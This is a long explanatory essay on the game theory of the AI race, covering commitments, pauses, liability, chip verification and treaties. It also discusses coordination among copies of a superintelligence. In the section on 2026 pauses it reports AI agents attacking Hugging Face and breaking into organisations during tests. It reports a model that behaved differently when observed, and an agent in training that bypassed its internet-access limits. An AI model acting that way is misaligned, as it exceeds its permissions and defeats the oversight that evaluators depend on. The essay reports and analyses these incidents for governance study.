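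A race can also create risk that a single, unhurried builder would avoid. Suppose the August post's figures still hold, except that q is 5 per cent if one side builds alone and 20 per cent if both rush. Building alone then yields 5. A side whose rival is already building does better to stay out, which yields −14, than to join the race, which yields −18. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It differs from both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Each side wants to convince the other that it will never stop, as in the commitment races described earlier.

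### Rivals who can see each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams each choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between teams, especially if taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does.

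They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its rivals can't work out how many precautions it would have to drop to win. If it learns that it is slightly behind, it can work that out, and the leader then has reason to drop some precautions too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

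At low risk, the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state of the race is for both to race. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while.

In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the boundaries between low, intermediate and high risk are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If safety advances at 90 per cent of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less by keeping pace with it.

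Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the rival's response is not delayed too long. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to decide how much to cut them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so they can also use information to punish a firm that speeds up. Publishing capabilities may therefore be essential to enforcing an agreement to hold back, but harmful if there isn't one.

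Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but they reject that case. They argue that advocates overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The dilemma's payoff table leaves out this effect because it treats the opponent's choice as fixed. When rivals can watch and respond to each other, a country that accelerates may lead its rival to race too.

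### Which races need regulation?

Not every risky race is a social dilemma. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who imitate whoever is doing best. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but they may lose everything they have gained if a disaster occurs.

If every developer is unsafe, the group earns its prizes s times as fast but keeps them only if no disaster occurs, so safety is better for the group if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s). The results below are for unsafe developers who are one and a half times as fast as safe ones.

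| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only in the middle range of risk. Punishing all unsafe developers helps there, but at lower risks it suppresses innovation that would have benefited the group. Han and colleagues instead modelled developers who can choose to promise each other that they will act safely, and only those who break the promise are punished. This reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing beneficial innovation at low risk. The punishment has to be effective, or some developers will promise safety and cheat.

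The model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Counting harm to the public as well would lower the risk at which safety becomes the better choice. Developers who never promised anything would still escape punishment, so a purely voluntary scheme would leave the public unprotected. Han and colleagues also report from earlier work that, as more developers join the race, the range of risk in which safety spreads without intervention disappears.

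### An index of tragedies

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the bleakest view of AI governance. He defines a structural tragedy by five conditions: there are several independent actors, each actor's defection harms the others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, everyone would prefer universal cooperation, and agreements are hard to enforce. He proves that universal defection is the only equilibrium under these conditions. But the third condition already assumes that defecting is best for everyone whatever the others do, so the proof can't show that AI developers are in this position. By the August post's calculation, they are in it only if q is below the crossover.

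Dasdan also treats bank runs as tragedies of this kind, but the bank run he describes is a stag hunt. A depositor gains by withdrawing if others might withdraw, but has no reason to panic if sure that everyone else will leave their money in.

To compare tragedies, Dasdan rates each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, converts these ratings to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and takes the geometric mean. Transformative AI scores 3,981, about four times the score of 1,000 for both climate change and nuclear rivalry, though he calls the difference "orders of magnitude". The size of the gap also depends on the scale, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the ratings counted as 1, 2, 3 and 4, AI would score only about 22 per cent higher than climate change.

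Dasdan also makes an arithmetical error. He gives today's competition over AI four high ratings and one extreme one, and says its index is about 1,000, but his formula gives 1,585. The ratings are his own judgements, so the index summarises his opinion of how hard AI is to govern and doesn't measure it independently.

### What decides the type of game

The race could be any of several games, and rivals may not be playing the same one. Which game each is playing depends mostly on how likely leaders think loss of control is, how much of the resulting harm they would bear, how much more they would gain by winning than by losing, whether one side's restraint reduces the danger, and how quickly each side can detect what the other is doing.

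| Game | When it arises | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Building alone pays, but both prefer a mutual pause to a race | Liability, fines, sharing the prize, or repeated dealings with good monitoring |
| Stag hunt | Building alone doesn't pay, but neither does being left behind | Verification and common knowledge of the risks |
| Chicken | Each wants to build alone but would rather give way than race | Agreement on who builds and how others share the benefits |
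| Deadlock | Both prefer a race to a pause | Better evidence of the risks, or regulation on behalf of outsiders |
| Harmony | Holding back is best whatever the rival does | Making sure that leaders understand the risks |

Liability can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the leaders who bore only 10 of the loss were also liable for the other 80, their expected payoff from building alone at a 20 per cent risk would fall from 6 to −10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The leaders would have to pay in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance, because nobody could sue them after an extinction.

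Verification is useful in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so governments can invest in it before they agree on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, it gives each side the assurance it needs to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, it lets the others punish a breach, but a side that can finish before they respond still has reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side may be close enough to break out.

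## Have AI developers and governments been able to bind themselves?

A commitment can secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if it is binding, visible, conditional, and backed by sufficient power and correct information. AI developers have published safety promises since 2023, and governments began to add their own in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one of the strongest of these promises but withdrew its central part in February 2026.

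### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a post about a later version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the company's earlier description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

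Version 3.0 removed that language. The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

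This fairly describes what happens to a lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma. But the old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

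The promise also depended on information that Anthropic turned out not to have. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

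Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold, or to conclude that it hadn't. Declaring that it had would have triggered very expensive safeguards, or even a pause.

A single company might also have been unable to provide some of the safeguards. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, nobody can currently protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

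Critics disagree about how much damage the reversal did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it made later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They judge that Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly, rather than keep it and fall behind or keep it and use the exception. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a more credible signal of danger than a worrying report, because it would have been so expensive, while a company can publish a report and carry on.

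The original policy had some effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic also built better filters to comply with its own rules. But the promise still wasn't binding. The board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee it, and the main thing Anthropic stood to lose by doing so was its reputation.

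### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive price or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
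| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could match at similar expense | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles a pledge to copy the other player, but a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against careless rivals, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider delaying.

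Williams and Freund also notice that the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't have any. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies that both followed the old rule would keep their safeguards strong, because neither would weaken them first, whereas under the new rule each would wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards and both would stay at the weaker level.

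Other developers have similar clauses. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

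Together, these clauses could lead every company to be only as careful as the least careful one. A company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its precautions may relax its own, which would give the rival a real reason to do the same. The companies' 2026 proposals were largely about public announcements and outside checks, which make this mistake less likely.

### Letters, pauses and accords

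In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The employees wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing committed nobody to anything, and people who disagreed about the danger could all sign.

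Companies did pause some training that summer, for their own reasons. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI then began to release the model, GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez reports that outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a model behaves differently under observation, even an honest company with thorough evaluators may not know whether it has met its own standard.

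In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what misbehaving agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps.

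1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with other governments, including China's.

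Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support.

Evaluators inside a company improve visibility and information, two of the conditions that the earlier promises met poorly. As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, they could also help rivals respond to a breach sooner. But evaluators who can only observe and report cannot stop a training run. The first step is the easiest for rivals to match because neither has to slow down.

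The second step may be illegal without government help. Competitors who agree to limit output usually count as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the same doubt under US antitrust law.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a release planned for October. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it alone would decide when the pause ended.

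These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that companies can escape a social dilemma, where most of the benefit of holding back goes to others. Each pause followed an incident at the company itself, when continuing could have led to more break-ins, lawsuits and lost customers. A company may pause to avoid these harms even if it doesn't care about the risk to everyone else.

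Governments promised less. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Romero quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

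Talks between governments can still be useful. If the race is a stag hunt, a working channel for incidents could supply some of the trust each side needs. It could also stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government agreed to train less, so neither had a promise from the other to check.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had voluntarily done towards meeting them. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum for an effective law.

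Amodei also describes a way to put pressure on rivals without a law. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This works like a selective incentive, since careful companies attract staff away from careless ones. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they fit in. The method is also limited to practices that matter to recruits and don't cost a company more than the recruits are worth.

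### Should one company stop alone?

If companies can't yet bind one another, one of them could still stop on its own. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this in an autumn 2026 essay, "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Under his definition of SURA, which Mowshowitz quotes, companies, their employees and countries should each stop or quit even if the race continues without them.

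Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. His fallback is Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises in four stages in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that take the danger seriously race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they pause together. They use the lead to make one system safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. A careful company that stops now will have no lead to use later, so Alexander thinks stopping alone would ruin Plan C and only slightly raise the chance of Plan A.

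Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and that much of the hope would then rest on Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict less than Alexander supposes. If a few people resigned and explained why, they could help both plans by alerting the public and putting pressure on the companies, even if a walkout by the whole staff of every careful company would not. He also rejects the argument that it is acceptable to build something dangerous because others will build it otherwise.

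They also disagree about the odds. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka replies that it is "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is highly uncertain, and thinks the companies could easily fail to carry out the plan even if it is sound.

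Buterin objects to Plan C because anybody can adopt it. He recalls an old essay in which Alexander urged people to prefer weapons that work better for whoever is right, such as logical argument, over weapons that work equally well for anyone. Racing ahead to be the one who makes AI safe works equally well for anyone, since each competitor can believe that it is the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race they wanted to avoid.

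### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest form of stopping alone. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, then works with other companies and countries on a shared definition. If others don't pause, it resumes training.

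The payoffs from the August post on the AI race show why the ability to resume matters. At a 20 per cent risk of losing control, each side expects −18 if both race, −26 if only the other builds, and 0 if neither does. Suppose a rival will keep racing unless this side stops first. If this side stops permanently and the rival doesn't follow, it ends up 8 worse off than if it had raced, so stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 31 per cent likely to follow. If a short trial pause that fails leaves this side only 1 worse off, that threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

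The trial also gives the rival a reason to pause too, even in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 5 per cent risk, a rival that could build alone would expect to gain 5. But if it knows that the first company will soon resume, refusing to pause gives it a brief head start and then a race worth −4.5, while pausing gives it 0. A company that pauses and then does what its rival did is close to copying the rival's choice. The calculation fails if even a short pause gives the rival a decisive lead.

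Irving does not think companies would be more willing to promise a pause if it depended on others pausing too. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. For example, a rival might announce that it had stopped its largest runs while continuing many smaller ones, and executives who wanted to keep training could say that this didn't count as a pause.

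Irving's trial pause doesn't remove this difficulty, because the company still has to decide at the end whether others have followed. But under a conditional promise, everyone keeps training while they argue about whether the condition has been met. During a trial pause, at least one company has already stopped training, and its rivals can respond to that.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would set the signal for a pause in advance. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses related research and notifies the other developers, who pause too. All of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The simplest version relies on public pressure, while stricter versions use an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Shared tests would give developers fewer excuses, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that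 the results may still be ambiguous when they matter most.

All of these are different from a pause that the United States and China agree on and verify. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, satirizes people who confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. A supporter proposes that both countries stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America stops. The supporter concedes that China might refuse or cheat, but never gets to discuss it.

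### Who would gain from a slower race?

Some critics suspect that AI companies are calling for restraint out of self-interest. The Tribune suggests that Amodei's plan could be an attempt to forestall regulation, and that companies would have too much influence over the operation and funding of an oversight body like the one Hassabis proposes. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, dismisses Anthropic's talk of an option to pause as "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for its public share offering. This complaint is reasonable under the first condition for a credible commitment, since a company gives up nothing by praising an option it never has to use.

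Others fear that companies that hold back would lose their lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) says he thinks companies can afford expensive precautions only if they are ahead and have some market power. If the leaders stopped, the trailing firms would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* illustrates how self-regulation fails under competition with the example of Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus.

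These two complaints apply to different pauses. A pause that binds only the leading developers helps those behind them, while one that binds every developer preserves the leaders' advantage. Developers who are behind therefore have little reason to join an industry-wide pause voluntarily unless it offers them something.

The same problem arises with China. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake it. Romero reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The restrictions can't reward cooperation if they stay in place whatever China does. If the United States offered to relax some of them in return for a verified slowdown, China would have a reason to accept, but cheating would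 also become more dangerous.

### What a fine would have to be

Laws can impose the penalty that voluntary promises lack. Several laws now require developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, a requirement based partly on the companies' own frameworks.

| Law | When penalties apply | Largest fine for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
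| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with sales of $40 billion a year, the European fine of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion, which is large enough to matter even to the biggest developers. An American fine of $1 million would equal about 13 minutes of sales. If regulators detected one violation in four, it would deter only violations that gained the company less than $250,000. The American fines would work mainly through publicity, or by adding up over many violations.

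California's law also lets the state's attorney general seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own published framework. But a company may amend its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, so the law binds it only to its current promises. This may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic, for example, meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and describes the more ambitious goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

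Fines also depend on somebody finding the violation. Under its own policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures about once a year, but not of whether the results were safe. The policy requires outside experts to review its full risk reports only in certain circumstances. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they are allowed to publish their criticisms. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

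Independent auditors are scarce. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss the industry's heavy reliance on METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the small budget of the US government's testing centre. Nathan Lambert, one of the guests, argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is, which would make a limit on how fast it advances hard to enforce. The guests also doubt that voluntary arrangements will last without legislation.

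The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further than the state laws. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill as introduced would create an emergency power to shut systems down and a licensing scheme for the very largest developers. It would also permanently override state laws and put one official at the Department of Commerce in charge of enforcement, so no state could step in if that official chose not to act. Mowshowitz adds that the bill doesn't require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

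### Counting chips

An agreement between countries requires someone to check what happens inside data centres. Törbel could enforce its grazing rule because neighbours could count cows. In AI, the nearest equivalent is specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than software. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them in enormous buildings, and only a few companies can make them.

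In early October, more than two dozen researchers proposed using this to enforce a pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but lack operations needed for training. People could keep using today's systems, but even a large stock of the new chips would be impractical for training new models. The chips might also run only approved models.

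Such chips would partly replace a promise not to train with an inability to do so. Inspectors would also need only watch a few factories instead of reading every company's code. But they would still have to account for the training chips that already exist, and chipmakers would have to stop selling a very profitable product. The plan also depends on nobody finding a way to train powerful models on the permitted chips, which becomes harder to guarantee over ten years of research.

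The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, are more pessimistic about a deal. Jeremie told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate only after an AI disaster kills many people, and says the United States currently has no technology that could reliably confirm a Chinese slowdown. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them more easily than a treaty. If the brothers are right, governments should develop ways to verify a slowdown before the disaster, because they won't have time afterwards.

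### Who punishes a state that breaks a treaty?

Even with perfect verification, the other members of a treaty learn only that someone has cheated. No world government can make a country join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty therefore lasts only if each member gains by staying and the other members gain by carrying out whatever they have threatened to do if it leaves or cheats.

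In a simple version of the argument, the players in the ten-person pot game are countries, and each contribution returns 3 to everyone. The countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to contribute, while the rest keep their 10.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with | Result for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 22 | Falls to 10, because the other three stop contributing |
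| 5 | 15 | 25 | Rises to 22, because the other four continue |
| 10 | 30 | None outside | Rises to 37, because the other nine continue |

Three countries would get only 9 each by contributing, less than the 10 each would get if nobody contributed, so they wouldn't contribute. That makes a treaty of four stable, because it would end if any member left. In a treaty of ten, the other members could threaten to stop contributing if one left, but carrying out the threat would reduce what each gets from 27 to 10. They would do better to keep contributing, and a country thinking of leaving can predict this, so the threat wouldn't deter it. The stable treaty therefore has four members, and the ten countries get 180 units in total instead of the 300 they would get if all of them contributed.

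Other punishments, such as cutting off trade with the deserter, run into the second-order free-rider problem. Every member benefits if the punishment keeps the treaty together, but the countries that impose it lose exports and risk retaliation.

Barrett found a partial answer in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members agreed not to trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, those outside lost more suppliers and customers, so joining became attractive even to governments that cared little about ozone. The treaty thus changed the payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma to something closer to a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do.

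A treaty on AI could use chips in the same way, by supplying them only to countries that accept inspection. It might also need few members at first, because few countries can train frontier models. If only the United States and China can punish each other, neither can leave the punishment to a third country. But a smaller country might later host a secret training run, and cutting off trade with it would protect everyone while hurting its main trading partners most. The treaty would need to specify in advance which of the other members must act and how they would all share the losses. Otherwise, each could wait for another to act first.

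## Would a single superintelligence act as one agent?

A treaty can fail because each member waits for another to punish violations. A superintelligence with no rivals would not have this problem if it acted as one agent.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

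A singleton can contain many minds. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, which could contain many agents pursuing separate goals. A singleton might not even need a government. Bostrom would also apply the term to a world where everyone came to follow a moral code that favoured others who followed it, if the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

A superintelligence also doesn't have to be a singleton. Bostrom counts a superintelligent machine as a singleton only if nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Two superintelligences of similar power could face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, even if each acted as a single agent.

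| | Nothing can threaten it | It has rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Its parts share one set of goals** | A unified superintelligence that controls the world | One of several unified AI systems |
| **Its parts have separate goals** | A democratic world republic | A present-day country |

Bostrom argues that every singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A world republic would do this by taxing and punishing citizens whose interests still conflicted, while a unitary agent wouldn't need to punish its own parts. A superintelligence could therefore have power over everyone else and still face internal dilemmas if the interests of its parts conflicted.

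### Copies with the same goal

Today's AI models run as many copies at once, each with its own instructions and information, and a superintelligence probably would too. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, but each cares about the total payoff instead of its own. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
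|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other copy does, so the dilemma is gone.

Identical copies don't automatically have these payoffs. If each copy's goal is "get as many points as I can", the two goals match word for word, but "I" refers to a different copy in each. Their goals conflict, like those of two passengers who each want the last seat on a bus. The copies then face the original payoffs, and both defect. A developer may accidentally create such copies by scoring each one on its own work.

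Copies could also care about one another to a limited extent. Suppose a copy values a unit for another copy at some fraction of a unit for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, so it will cooperate if the fraction is above one half. The table applies the same calculation to the ten-person pot game.

| Choice | Loss to the copy | Net gain to the others | How much it must value the others' units |
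|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | More than 50% of its own |
| Contributing to the ten-person pot | 7 | 27 | More than 26% |
| Punishing a free rider, who then contributes once | 1 | 17 | More than 6% |

Copies could therefore be unified enough to enforce a rule on one another and still not unified enough to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

Shared goals also don't settle who should do what. Suppose nine copies care only about the group's total, and one of them should spend 4 units to correct a free rider because the correction is worth 20 to the group. If they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, their best strategy is for each to act with a probability of about 18 per cent. Nobody acts about one time in six, and sometimes several copies do. The group still does much better than nine selfish contributors, none of whom would act. Numbering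 the copies in advance would solve the rest of the problem.

### Copies that reason alike

Copies that care only about themselves might still cooperate if they know they reason alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. He argues in *Sanity and Survival* (1985) that if reason alone determines the right choice, all rational players in the same position will make the same one, just as every child who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player does better if everyone cooperates, so a rational player who understands this, and knows the others do too, will cooperate.

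Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which counted as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Most of the cooperators had reasons other than the idea he was testing. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

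One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, said that his choice wouldn't affect what anybody else did, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed. Causal decision theory generalizes this reasoning, holding that an agent should judge an action only by what it would cause. On this view, a copy can use its own reasoning to predict what the other will do, but the prediction gives it no reason to cooperate, because defecting gains it 1 whatever the other does.

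Hofstadter would cooperate even if the others' answers were already sealed in envelopes. He says that any reasoning that leads him to defect will already have led them to defect. He claims only that his choice tells him what the envelopes contain, not that it changes their contents.

Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Fourny (2017) connects their answer to the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that an agent's choice is independent of the past. People who take only the closed box reject that assumption.

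An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose can cooperate even if the two are only similar, not identical. If it thinks their choices will match with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3 − 2*p* from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above 75 per cent. A causal decision theorist would reject this calculation even at 99 per cent, unless one copy's choice caused the other's, as when a machine forces them to match.

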